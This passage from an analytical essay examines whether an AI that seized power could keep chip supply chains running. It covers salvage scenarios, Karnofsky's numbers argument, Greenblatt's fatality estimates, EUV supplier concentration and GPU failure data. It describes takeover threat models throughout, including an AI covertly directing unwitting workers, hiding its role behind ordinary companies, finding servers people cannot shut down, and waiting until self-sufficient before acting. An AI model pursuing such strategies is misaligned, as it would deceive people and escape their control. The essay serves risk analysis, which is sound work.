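Byrnes also claimed that the AI's task would be easier than the present supply chain suggests, because companies built that chain to make chips cheaply in large numbers and had little reason to keep it simple. His example is electron-beam lithography, which draws a pattern on the wafer with a beam of electrons. He said that electron-beam machines print finer patterns than EUV machines and are far easier to build, but are so slow that the AI might need millions of them, in warehouses covering square kilometres. No company would pay for that, but an AI with no competitors might. He added that the AI might even grow brain-like computing hardware in vats.

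Low cost and simplicity are different goals, but some of the complexity of chipmaking comes from physics and would remain in a slow, wasteful factory. Making even a few chips requires extremely pure silicon. Millions of electron-beam machines would also need their own vacuum pumps, electronics and precision parts, so the AI would have to build a large machine industry before it had many chips.

The reader next objected that the grid would collapse within days, generators would break within weeks or months, and the AI would have at most two weeks of electricity. The reader cited two Reddit comments, one from a forum on surviving zombies. Byrnes replied that he had included solar panels so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. He admitted that home solar systems often shut down when the grid does, as they do where he lives, but thought a resourceful electrical engineer could get around this with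 car batteries, wires and the electronics already attached to the panels.

The reader then said they had missed that assumption. They agreed that, given it, an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly, and that a misaligned AI was therefore a threat to humanity's existence. Earlier in the exchange they had suggested, without giving a calculation, that an AI that took over before automating the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots, because it would have little compute and fewer resources within easy reach. The reader still expected the first dangerous AI systems to need more compute than Byrnes assumed.

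The number of solar panels needed depends heavily on that last disagreement. A gaming GPU drawing 300 watts all day uses 7.2 kilowatt-hours. In a moderately sunny place, a 400-watt panel produces about 1.6 kilowatt-hours a day, so the GPU would need four or five panels, plus batteries for the night. An AI that needed a whole Rubin rack, at about 200 kilowatts, would need around 3,000 panels as well as working pumps and coolers. It could still get that power by taking over a small solar farm, but two robots would have a much harder time setting up the equipment.

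Compute also limits how many robots the AI could control. In another LessWrong discussion, a defender of the salvage scenario said some people seem to think an AI will always need at least 10,000 good GPUs for each robot it operates. At that ratio, 100 million salvaged GPUs would run only 10,000 robots, surely too few to rebuild a chip industry, but they could run 100 million robots if each needed one GPU. The defender thought each robot would need far fewer than 10,000, and didn't expect the robots to get stuck.

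Another participant there suspected that the robots themselves would be the problem. If a robot built a second one from old car parts, the copy would be less reliable and less precise, and the work would wear out the original. If each generation were 10 per cent less precise than the one before, the tenth would be about 39 per cent as precise as the first.

This is a serious problem if robots simply copy each other. But people have repeatedly used rough tools to make more precise ones by measuring and correcting errors. For example, machinists can make three metal plates very flat, without a flat plate to start from, by comparing them in pairs and scraping off the high spots. The AI would also find finished machine tools in workshops and, as another participant noted, perhaps a thousand robots in a single factory. The danger is greatest at the start, when one accident could destroy the only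 robot. The participant who raised the objection concluded that an AI would take less risk by waiting until it was self-sufficient.

### The claims behind both routes

Automation and salvage share some factual claims, and each needs others of its own.

| Claim | Needed for | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| AI can learn unwritten manufacturing skills from data or by trial and error. | Both | Skilled people remain necessary, or chips run out before the AI has learned. |
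| Robots can become dexterous and durable enough to maintain fabs, mines and power plants. | Both | The last tasks still need people. |
| Companies will automate obscure suppliers as well as famous chipmakers. | Automation | One missing chemical or spare part could stop production. |
| Existing chips, panels and motors can last for decades. | Salvage | The AI has a much shorter deadline. |
| A capable AI can run on a few salvaged chips. | Salvage | It can't power or control enough robots. |
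| A much simpler supply chain can make useful chips. | Salvage, though it would also help automation | The AI has to rebuild something close to today's industry. |

Engineers have published very little that would test these claims directly. Epoch AI has called for detailed engineering studies of what people could build with large numbers of capable AI systems, but could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system in an economy with abundant robot labour. Generating electricity is probably an easier problem than making chips.

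## The case that an AI need not replace human industry to prevail

Automation and salvage would both end with machines making chips without people. Some writers on AI risk think an AI wouldn't need to get that far, because it could gain lasting control much earlier and let people go on running the mines, power grids and fabs. Cotra acknowledged this possibility in Planned Obsolescence, so she thinks developers should put safety measures in place before a self-sufficient AI population exists.

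Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI systems with roughly human abilities could become numerous and rich enough to defeat humanity. Others expect people would keep making chips for an AI because it paid, deceived or threatened them, or because they didn't know they were working for it.

### The argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published in Cold Takes in 2022, Karnofsky argued that AI systems could defeat humanity, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Other writers had concentrated on a superintelligence with abilities far beyond any person's, but Karnofsky thought AI with roughly human abilities would be dangerous too, because there could be so many copies of it.

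His calculation relies on the fact that training a model takes far more compute than running it. He imagined an AI that could do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Adapting figures from an earlier report by Cotra, he assumed that training it would take 10^30 operations and running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. The compute for training could then run copies for

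10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years in total. If the developer had trained the model in a year, the same machines could run about 300 million copies at once. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Since the copies wouldn't sleep, they would put in as many hours as 1.3 billion people working 40 hours a week. Karnofsky expected them to earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to fit more copies on each machine.

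The number of copies depends on the ratio of the computing power used to train the model to the computing power needed to run each copy. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth of the report's central estimate. With the central estimate, the same training run would yield only 30 million copies. He notes, however, that using the report's central estimates throughout would have strengthened his case. Today's installed base of computing hardware would give a different count.

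When the Cold Takes post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader pointed out that a developer renting its machines might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run copies. The reply was that a developer whose speculative project had succeeded could probably raise the same amount again. Another reader thought a self-improving AI might have to keep using a large share of the compute used to train it, leaving less for extra copies.

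Karnofsky treats the first few hundred million copies as a starting point, and he expects the AI systems to buy more computing power and build factories too. They might not need new chips at first, because they could rent accelerators that were already running. If they won quickly enough, a shortage of new chips might come too late to matter. They would still need constant electricity, though, and people run the power stations and could switch off the data centres. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but it doesn't reassure him much, because he expects a large population of them to find servers that people couldn't shut down, perhaps with help from human allies. He doesn't estimate how likely that is.

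He also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the AI systems would want to overthrow humanity and would work together. One forum reader suspected that even small differences in their goals could end the cooperation. The reply was that systems built by similar methods might have more in common with each other than with people. This is more plausible for copies of a single model than for models from rival companies, so the argument is more convincing if one developer is far ahead. Another reader thought people would have a better reason to unite than the sides in a civil war do, since almost everyone would lose if the AI systems won, but admitted that humanity has a mixed record on global problems.

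### People who keep the fabs running

In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take up a question like Heninger's about how an AI would get the industry it needs. They argue that an AI can start with the computers and industrial machines people have already made. It could then use existing robots to build better robot factories, and so on until it no longer needed people.

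During that period, many people might work for an AI without deciding to. Someone who polishes wafers or purifies chemicals seldom knows which data centre will get the finished chips. If an AI controlled the customer, or merely advised its managers, these workers' jobs would look the same and they would still be paid.

Cotra and Lee also discussed a more obvious arrangement, a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and directs people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

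Heninger replied in the AI Impacts post that specialists spread over many countries would be hard to win over, and a calculation supports him. If an AI needed the agreement of 1,000 irreplaceable specialists, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all would agree would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent.

Few specialists are irreplaceable, however, and an AI that acted through ordinary companies wouldn't need anyone's loyalty. The reply works best against an AI that rules openly. Governments already use export controls to keep chip equipment and materials from their rivals, and they would have far more reason to do so if an AI had visibly taken over a country. Such an AI would need to control every important supplier country or hide its role in the others.

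Threats would also work badly in a fab. A technician who resented the work could ruin wafers with a slightly wrong setting that might look like an honest mistake. Rulers have often forced people to dig or harvest, but it is much easier to check whether someone has dug a ditch than whether a deposition machine has the best settings.

### How many people an AI would need

How hard it is to keep people at work by any of these means depends on how many people an AI needs. Cotra guesses that the number is now tens of millions, and would like someone to work out how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems.

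She says the danger depends heavily on whether an AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a few people who sided with it or gave in to its threats might be enough. Fewer workers would also cost less. At $100,000 a year each, ten million workers would cost a trillion dollars a year, while ten thousand would cost a billion, which many companies could pay. It would also be easier to isolate ten thousand people or mislead them about their work.

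Lee doubts that the number of people needed could fall to thousands. Besides his example of a mine in Chile, he mentions logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and crawling under buildings to connect them. An AI couldn't gather the people for these jobs in one place. His own estimate is tens of millions, but he allows that the total could be millions or hundreds of millions.

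Scattered work may not require tens of millions of people. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for shifts and holidays. If an AI depended on 50,000 mines, power stations, factories and repair depots, with one such post at each site, it would need 250,000 people. Reaching tens of millions would take an average of a hundred or more posts per site, or far more sites. Lee's examples therefore give good reason to doubt Cotra's figure of thousands, but weaker reason to expect tens of millions after heavy automation.

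The workers would also need food, medicine, housing and teachers for their successors. Unless machines supplied all this, an AI that needed a quarter of a million workers would have to support a much larger human population.

Lee also says that an AI needing only a thousand human bodies could get by with humanoid robots that broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. If so, an AI that close to self-sufficiency might not need human workers for long. Cotra had a slightly different scenario in mind, in which millions of robots do most of the work and people handle the remaining awkward tasks. The robots might fail at those tasks however many spares the AI had.

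### Survival and control

This is consistent with Heninger's argument, because an AI that kept people at work would be avoiding the risk he described. But it makes the argument less reassuring. The supply chain might protect many lives for as long as the AI needed the labour, while doing little to keep people in charge. Two of Karnofsky's three kinds of defeat, enslavement and containment, leave people alive.

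The dependence would still limit how an AI could gain control. It would have to avoid a war that wrecked the fabs in Taiwan or cut them off from their suppliers, unless it already had enough chips to last until it could build new fabs. The AI copies Karnofsky describes might be numerous enough to win a fight but still lose the industry they would need afterwards. An AI in that position would have reason to prefer a quiet takeover, or to wait.

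*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power. Greenblatt guesses that there would be about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. Together, these estimates imply that about half of all people would die in expectation (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35), and any survivors would have lost power.

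He calls the notes speculative and low-effort, and one commenter thought he had greatly overstated the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people. He attributes about 15 of the 25 percentage points to industrial expansion, in which AI systems that no longer need people destroy the conditions for human life as they build. He also suggests that sparing people could help an AI keep human allies during a transition. Dependence on chip workers would lengthen that transition, and most of the danger would come after it.

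Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI's dependence on chip workers to protect people only briefly. In "Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution," from *If Anyone Builds It*, they consider an AI that happens to like symmetrical objects. People make plenty of symmetrical car wheels, but factories designed to make symmetrical objects could produce more of them, so the AI would have no reason to keep people for that. By the same reasoning, an AI would keep chip workers only until machines could do their jobs better. Lee expects people and robots to remain complementary for a long time, so he would expect the protection to last longer.

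### Workers who can stop production

Workers an AI cannot replace can refuse to work. If an AI needed millions of them to work willingly, it might have to give them things they wanted, perhaps including some say over what it did. Similarly, governments that depend on taxes from skilled workers generally have more reason to look after them than governments that depend on oil revenue.

A dispute at Samsung, the world's largest maker of DRAM, the type of memory in HBM, gives some idea of this power. Reuters' *Samsung Workers Plan Major Strike Over Bonuses* (2026) reports that nearly 48,000 employees signed up for an 18-day strike in May over their share of the profits from the AI boom. One analyst estimated that the strike could disrupt 3 to 4 per cent of the world's DRAM supply. An earlier one-day action had cut a fab's output by 58 per cent during a night shift, according to Thubron's *Samsung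 offered chip workers a $340,000 bonus to avoid a strike* (2026). The company settled just before the 18-day strike was due to begin. AFP's *Samsung workers approve massive bonus deal after big AI profits* (2026) reports that the chip division will pay out 12 per cent of its operating profit in bonuses each year for ten years, mostly in shares. About 78,000 employees could receive roughly $370,000 each this year.

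The dispute also showed how limited this power can be. A court ordered Samsung's workers to maintain essential staffing at some facilities, which the company said would require 7,087 people to report for work. The deal also divided the workforce. A smaller union, representing staff outside the chip division, went to court to block it. So many members left the largest union that it reportedly no longer represented a majority (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*). At SK hynix, Samsung's smaller rival, workers settled separately in September after rejecting a first offer (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*).

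Samsung's workers wanted money, which an AI that controlled a profitable company could offer them. Their leverage would help keep people in control only if they knew about the AI and were willing to refuse good pay to stop it. Their leverage would also act slowly, because a strike at every fab in the world would halt the supply of new accelerators but leave the existing ones running. An AI with plenty of spares could wait for the strikers to give in. Power-station and grid workers could affect an AI within hours.

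Automation would further reduce the leverage, and some workers are already trying to prevent that. The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) reports that, as the Samsung deal set off demands in other industries, unions have asked for both bigger bonuses and protection against losing jobs to AI.

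## How many suppliers, skills and workers an AI chip depends on

Both the power that chip workers have over an AI and the effort an AI would need to replace them depend on how many things the industry has to get right. A supply chain's breadth is the number of inputs a factory needs at once, such as machines, gases and spare parts. Its depth is the number of tiers of suppliers behind each input. For example, a factory buys a machine from one firm, which buys its optics from another, which buys materials and tools from others. An AI with enough robots could work on many inputs at the same time, so breadth would mostly add to the labour it needs. Depth would make the work take longer, because some steps have to wait for others, such as building the test equipment for a mirror before testing it.

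### From an accelerator down to a mirror

TSMC prints the finest layers of Rubin's processor dies with EUV machines. Only ASML sells those machines, but it buys most of what goes into them. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, suppliers provide about 80 per cent of its bill of materials, the list of everything its products contain. Only about 900 of its 5,100 suppliers provide parts and modules for its products. Those 900 cover ASML's whole range, which includes DUV machines and inspection equipment as well as EUV machines.

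Two of these suppliers matter more than the others. Carl Zeiss SMT, a German optics company, is ASML's only source of mirrors and other critical optics. ASML warns that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss could not make them for a long period. According to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*, only two sites in the world, Oberkochen and Wetzlar, can build the optical systems, and Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can ship. TRUMPF, another German company, makes the laser that produces the EUV light.

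ZEISS's *The light behind the digital age* gives part counts for the optics of a standard EUV machine, and ZEISS has also published part counts for the newer High-NA type, which prints finer lines. TRUMPF (2025) describes its latest laser, which it planned to put into series production this year. Tom's Hardware reports that ZEISS uses the test chamber in the last row to check High-NA mirrors.

| Module or tool | Company | Parts | Weight |
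|---|---|---|---|
| Illumination system, standard EUV | Zeiss | 15,000 | 1.5 tonnes |
| Projection optics, standard EUV | Zeiss | 20,000 | 2 tonnes |
| Illumination system, High-NA | Zeiss | about 25,000 | over 6 tonnes |
| Projection optics, High-NA | Zeiss | over 40,000 | about 12 tonnes |
| Drive laser | TRUMPF | over 450,000 | over 20 tonnes |
| Vacuum chamber for testing High-NA mirrors | Zeiss | over 100,000 | over 150 tonnes |

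The laser has to be so large partly because the mirrors waste most of the light. Each one reflects at most 70 per cent of what reaches it. *ASML* (2026), from the newsletter Frontier | Winston, counts about eleven reflections on the way to the wafer, which would leave 0.7^11, or about 2 per cent, of the light. To make enough light, the laser has to hit 60,000 droplets of tin a second. It hits each droplet twice, first to spread it out and then to heat it to about 220,000°C.

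The laser has about 13 times as many parts as the standard optics, but the optics limit ASML's production. A part count includes every identical screw and doesn't measure precision. ZEISS says that if one of its EUV mirrors were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre. A standard mirror takes months to make and a High-NA mirror around a year, according to Frontier | Winston.

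Each module has its own suppliers and tools. Zeiss corrects the last errors in a mirror's surface with a beam of ions that removes material atom by atom. It then adds up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, so that the weak reflections from the layers reinforce one another. Zeiss developed this coating with Fraunhofer IOF, a German research institute, and says more than 1,200 European partners helped it develop EUV optics. Some of these partners may also be among ASML's 900 suppliers. TRUMPF has relied on Access Laser for the precise beam that its amplifiers boost to as much as 40 kilowatts, according to the optics.org feature *EUV laser amplifier system*.

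An AI with the drawings for a mirror would still need the ion-beam machine, the coating machine and the test chamber. The chamber alone has about three times as many parts as the complete optics of a standard machine.

Like robots, the lasers, vacuum pumps and polishing machines used in chipmaking contain chips, mostly older kinds, so an AI would need chips to build the machines that make chips. At first it would have to take those chips from stock or scrapped equipment.

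Multiplying the number of suppliers at each tier overstates the chain's size. If each of ASML's 900 product suppliers had 900 suppliers of its own, and each of those had 900 more, the third tier would contain 729 million companies, probably more than exist in the world. The same makers of steel, bearings, valves and solvents must therefore appear many times. Each further tier adds fewer new inputs, although by then the chain includes most kinds of heavy industry.

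### Inputs that only a few companies make

One to three companies hold most of the world market for many of the inputs to a leading accelerator. The table gives their approximate combined shares for 2025 and 2026. It describes the shares in words for smaller markets, where the only figures are estimates by analysts or the companies themselves.

| Input | Main makers | Country | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
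| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | All |
| EUV optics | Carl Zeiss SMT | Germany | All |
| Drive lasers for EUV | TRUMPF | Germany | All or nearly all |
| Leading-edge processors | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Nearly all, with TSMC far ahead |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Nearly all |
| Advanced packaging for accelerators | TSMC | Taiwan | Most |
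| Insulating film for chip packages | Ajinomoto | Japan | Nearly all |
| Photoresists for EUV | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | Japan | Most |
| Machines that write EUV masks with many electron beams | IMS Nanofabrication, NuFlare | Austria, Japan | Nearly all |
| Machines that inspect masks with EUV light | Lasertec | Japan | Nearly all |
| Silicon wafers, 300 mm | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | Japan | About half |
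| High-purity quartz for crucibles | Sibelco, The Quartz Corp | United States (mines) | Most |

The chip supply chain was already concentrated in 2021, when the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, and Boston Consulting Group counted more than 50 points where one region held over 65 per cent of the world market. *The myth of AI sovereignty*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from April 2026, describes a chain that still has many such points. It adds that the purest polysilicon comes from a small number of producers, with important plants in the United States, Germany and Japan.

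The makers in the table are in at least seven countries. An AI that controlled the industry of only one country, even the United States or Taiwan, would still have to buy most of the inputs from other countries. If it had killed everyone, its robots would have to reach and run sites on three continents.

Market shares show who sells an input today, but other companies may also be able to make it. Dan Kim was chief economist of the US government office that subsidised new chip factories. In ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, he distinguishes capacity, the volume a country can produce, from capability, knowing how to make the product at any volume. Capability would matter most to an AI trying to survive. If Shin-Etsu and SUMCO vanished, the world would be short of wafers, but companies in Germany, Taiwan and South Korea would still know how to make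 them. If Zeiss vanished, no other company could supply working EUV optics.

Memory is easier to replace than processors. Kim says the three large DRAM makers' chips are roughly interchangeable because they follow common standards. When he worked at SK hynix, its chief executive didn't want too large a share of some customers' orders, so that those customers would have other suppliers. HBM is less interchangeable because manufacturers have to fit it to a particular accelerator. Processors have no common standard. Kim says moving a GPU or even a simple power chip to a new fab takes two to three years because the fab has to show that it can make the chip properly.

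An AI that took over TSMC's working production lines for Rubin would avoid that delay, but would face it if those lines were destroyed and it had to move production to a Samsung or Intel fab. Kim warns that even the best fabs can't make every product, and that a Chinese fab using older technology may get better yields than TSMC on some chips.

### The people who keep the chain running

ASML employs more than 44,000 people, TSMC more than 80,000 and Samsung's chip division about 78,000. The consultancy Deloitte estimated in 2022 that over two million people worldwide worked directly in semiconductors. Cotra's and Lee's guesses of tens of millions are higher partly because an AI also depends on people who run mines, power grids and transport.

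Company headcounts overstate how many people an AI would have to replace just to keep making existing products. ASML has more than 16,000 research and development staff, over a third of its workforce. An AI that needed only today's machines could do without most of their work, and without sales and legal departments. But some development engineers also solve production problems, so the AI would lose some of its ability to fix them.

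The essential staff Samsung asked for during a planned strike would be only about 9 per cent of its chip division, even though the company had a reason to ask for a high number. But those workers would presumably have protected equipment and materials without keeping up full production, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people it takes to make good chips month after month.

The people who remain in a highly automated fab mostly do three kinds of work.

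- **Maintenance.** Technicians clean chambers, replace worn parts and align machines after a repair. ASML has around 10,000 customer support staff for thousands of machines in fabs around the world, which works out at only a few people per machine across all shifts. Chipmakers have their own technicians as well.
- **Fault-finding.** Suppose a fab's yield falls from 80 to 60 per cent. The cause could be one chamber of one machine that the wafers passed through weeks earlier, and the fault might show only on wafers that had also gone through a second machine. Engineers compare the histories of good and bad wafers, guess at a cause, run test wafers and open the suspect machine.
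- **Process tuning.** Temperatures, gas flows and exposure settings drift and need correcting. Engineers also have to find workable settings, known as a recipe, whenever a fab introduces a new product or machine.

Software has taken over part of this work. In lithography, inspection machines measure the printed features, a program compares them with the intended pattern, and the scanner corrects later exposures. ASML can make these corrections chip by chip and already sells software that automates the loop. It also expects AI to improve the diagnosis of faults at customers' sites. AI is well suited to comparing thousands of wafer histories, but Lee expects robots to struggle with opening a vacuum chamber and putting it back together without contaminating it.

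TRUMPF's account of its service work suggests that companies can write down or teach more of these skills than the argument from tacit knowledge implies. In an interview published by TRUMPF, two of its service managers say that technicians spend most of their time on installation and preventing faults. TRUMPF trains ASML employees, partly through online courses, to carry out over 95 per cent of service actions on the lasers by themselves. That is encouraging for an AI that could study the same courses, but TRUMPF's own experts still handle the remaining actions, which are probably the hardest.

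Evidence about how long people take to learn the trade is also mixed. ASML says that engineers with the expertise it needs are scarce and can't usually be hired from other industries, and that learning takes longer as its products become more complex. Yet 52 per cent of its employees, more than 20,000 people, have worked there for less than five years, and the company has kept its position. Those newcomers could learn from experienced colleagues, though, whom an AI would lack if it had killed or alienated them.

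Kim estimates that once a fab is built, bringing in know-how, training the right people and getting the recipes right takes about two years. He assumes that experts from elsewhere are willing to help, so his estimate is better evidence about a cooperative transfer, or one in which people don't know they are helping an AI, than about starting alone.

### When every input has to work

A simple calculation shows why a long list of essential inputs is worrying for an AI that has to reproduce them. Suppose it needed 500 inputs, had a 99 per cent chance of reproducing each, and succeeded or failed at each independently. The chance that it reproduced them all would be

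0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066,

or about 0.7 per cent. An AI that was nearly certain to succeed at any particular task would almost certainly fail overall. To have an even chance, it would need a 99.86 per cent chance of success on each input. With a 95 per cent chance on each, overall success would be practically impossible.

The calculation leaves out much of what a real engineer would do, such as trying again after a failure. It also ignores that some inputs have substitutes or could be taken from stock, and that some skills serve many inputs. Changing any of these assumptions changes the answer greatly.

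| Assumption | Calculation | Chance that all 500 inputs work |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each input | 0.99^500 | 0.7% |
| Stockpiles cover half the inputs | 0.99^250 | 8% |
| Success depends on 20 shared skills, each with a 99% chance | 0.99^20 | 82% |
| A second, independent attempt after any failure | (1 − 0.01²)^500 | 95% |

Having a substitute material or method has the same effect for an AI as a second attempt. For example, ASML, Canon and Nikon all make DUV machines, so an AI that couldn't keep one company's design running might manage with another's. There is no such alternative for EUV machines.

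The existing machines are a large stockpile. ASML says that about 95 per cent of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and that it reuses 90 per cent of the parts that come back from customers and its own factories. ZEISS has delivered more than 300 EUV optical systems. An AI that inherited these machines could repair some with parts from others and delay learning to make mirrors for years. Consumables are much harder to stockpile. An AI would have to learn to make photoresists early because they spoil, usually within months to a year or so.

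Retries help much less if the failures have a common cause. Suppose half of the 1 per cent risk on each input came from bad luck and half from a missing ability that another try wouldn't fix. A second attempt would then raise the overall chance of success from 0.7 per cent to only about 8 per cent. Retries may also be slower than the earlier estimate of four rounds a year, since ASML now says that turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months.

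An AI could copy a skill to all its robots, so skills needed for many inputs would help it more than they help people. But if its robots lacked one of these skills, such as very fine work by touch, the supply of hundreds of inputs might fail at once.

The calculation also treats partial success as total failure. A worse photoresist or a slightly misaligned machine usually lowers the yield before it stops production. Several mediocre inputs can still combine to make the yield very low, as small error rates do over a thousand process steps, but an AI could often produce some chips while it improved the weakest input.

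The calculation therefore supports only the conclusion that an AI with one chance to get everything right, no stockpiles and no time would almost certainly fail. An AI with spare machines and years to experiment might succeed, and its odds would depend less on the number of inputs than on whether any of them required an ability it couldn't acquire.

### How much of the chain physics requires

The number of suppliers today partly reflects how companies chose to divide the work. When ASML started in 1984, it had little money, so it bought lenses, motors and other hardware from outside. Its Japanese competitors Nikon and Canon made their own lenses and much of the rest, according to Frontier | Winston. An AI that ran the whole chain as one organisation would need no separate suppliers, but its robots would still have to do every task. A supplier count can therefore understate the difficulty,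 because one supplier may do many difficult things, or overstate it, because many suppliers may sell interchangeable parts such as screws.

Cost explains much of the concentration. ASML says EUV parts are so complex that buying them from more than one supplier is often economically impractical, which doesn't mean that only one company could make them. It calls its policy in many cases "single sourcing, dual competence", which presumably means that it buys from one firm while making sure another could do the work. Kim sees the same pressure at fabs, where companies seeking efficiency qualify everything in one place. When his office tried to bring Taiwanese suppliers to America, they told him to come back when there was a third fab, because exporting made more sense until then.

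The race to improve chips also makes the supply chain more complex. The World Economic Forum article argues that companies specialised so narrowly because that produced the fastest innovation, and that a country copying ASML or TSMC would be several generations behind by the time it finished. This is a strong argument against a government trying to compete, but it hardly applies to an AI with no competitors left, which could use the same design for decades.

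*Europe is terrified of semiconductor irrelevance* (Hetzner, 2022) reports that ASML told European policymakers in 2022 that a self-sufficient European chip supply chain was virtually impossible. ASML sells to fabs all over the world and was asking for support for the European industry, so it wasn't neutral. The 2021 trade-body report estimated that making every region self-sufficient would take at least $1 trillion of extra investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 per cent. Asked whether subsidies could end America's dependence on China and Taiwan, Kim said that $39 billion could not and $3 trillion perhaps could, but he saw no reason to spend it. These figures are for people who already have the necessary experts or can hire them, so they don't show how hard self-sufficiency would be for an AI without such experts.

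Other parts of the chain exist because companies need to work fast. Suppose an AI wanted to make 1,000 Rubin-sized accelerators a month, each with two large processor dies. At the defect rate used earlier for illustration, a wafer would provide about 27 good dies, so the AI would need roughly 75 wafers. If each wafer needed 20 EUV exposures, the AI would need 1,500 exposures a month. ASML's current standard machine can expose 220 wafers an hour, so it would finish in about seven hours, and a machine a hundred times slower would still finish within the month.

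A slower machine could use a much weaker laser, which would remove some of the 450,000 parts. Companies have had little reason to look for ways to use fewer parts. *EUV complexity*, an optics.org feature, gives a count of more than 457,000 parts for an earlier TRUMPF laser. TRUMPF has since completely redesigned the laser, improving its reliability and energy use but leaving the number of parts about the same. Nobody has shown how few parts a slower machine would need.

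Slowing the machine down wouldn't make its other requirements easier. The mirrors would need to be just as smooth, the masks just as free of defects, and each layer just as well aligned with the one below. Longer exposures would make alignment harder, since the wafer would have to stay steady for longer. An AI willing to make chips slowly could probably use a much simpler laser, but it would still have to produce optics that only Zeiss can make now.

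## How long AI chips and data centres would last without people

An AI that could not yet make chips would need to start making them before its existing ones stopped working. Heninger estimated that a GPU lasts about five to seven years. Byrnes thought chips could last for decades, while a reader who disagreed with him expected the hardware to fail within weeks or months. The estimates differ partly because people confuse three different lifetimes and partly because they count every fault as a dead chip.

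### Physical, economic and accounting life

A chip's physical life ends when it can no longer run, even after a reset or repair. Its economic life ends when it no longer earns enough to cover its costs. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner's accounts spread its purchase price.

Amazon lengthened the accounting life of its servers from three years to four in 2020, and by 2023 Amazon, Google and Microsoft all used six, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Among newer companies that rent out AI chips, Nebius uses four years, Lambda five and CoreWeave six. A longer accounting life raises reported profits, so these choices are weak evidence of how long the hardware lasts.

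AI hardware may lose its economic value before it stops working. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, reports an estimate by Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates that this takes about three years. By Brightman's figures, an H100, NVIDIA's main data-centre GPU of the Hopper generation, made a profit of $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. Tully notes that the equipment could physically run much longer, but it loses value because newer chips do far more work for the same electricity.

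Brightman's costs include the purchase price and investors' expected return. An AI that had seized its chips would pay neither, but it would still need electricity. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Mihir Kshirsagar argues that an old chip becomes worthless once its power and cooling cost more than its work would earn. He reports that H100s rented for about $2.10 an hour in December 2025, down from more than $8. But at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, an H100 and its share of the cooling use only about ten cents of electricity an hour. An AI short of power would run its newest chips first and keep the older ones as spares.

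### Dead chips and chips that only need a restart

The most detailed public record of modern accelerators comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 448 NVIDIA A100s and 608 H100s. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analyses its logs for 895 days of A100 operation and 146 days of H100 operation, counting errors serious enough to stop a user's job or take a server offline. The A100s had 14,821 such errors, but engineers replaced only four A100s, all because they would no longer start up. The H100s had 1,821 errors and two replacements, both for memory faults.

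That works out at about 0.4 per cent of the A100s and 0.8 per cent of the H100s a year. These rates are rough because there were so few failures, and they exclude a testing period in which engineers replaced faulty hardware. The chips also ran in fairly easy conditions, at 51 and 41 per cent average utilisation, with liquid cooling that kept them near 40°C. Delta is a single site, and *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025), which covers 10,693 Ampere GPUs on three supercomputers, cautions that one machine's settings and workloads can bias such results.

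Most of the errors needed no new hardware. The largest group on the A100s, 8,863 errors, came from the unit that manages memory access, and a bug in a user's program can cause such errors. Another 1,922 came from the links between GPUs, and Delta's engineers considered most of them harmless. Another 3,857 came from a small helper processor on the GPU, and nearly all of these left the GPU unusable until someone reset it or rebooted the server.

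A server with A100s had one of these helper-processor errors every 590 hours on average, or about every 25 days. If the errors were evenly spread and nothing ever reset the GPUs, nine in ten servers would have had at least one within two months. So a data centre that nobody managed at all could fail within months, even if no chip had died. But an AI that controlled the site's management network could reset the GPUs without anyone on site. The H100s had only three such errors, or one per server every 20 years.

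An H100 had one memory error that the hardware couldn't correct for every ten years of running, compared with one every 32 years for an A100. Cui and colleagues suggest that the H100's larger memory, lower signalling voltage and taller stacks, which are harder to cool, may explain the difference. The A100s had only 34 of these memory errors, and errors in the helper processor, links and other critical parts were more than 170 times as common. In an earlier count, which included the testing period and other GPUs of the same generation, they were about 30 times as common. The H100s had 24 uncorrectable memory errors and three errors from the helper processor.

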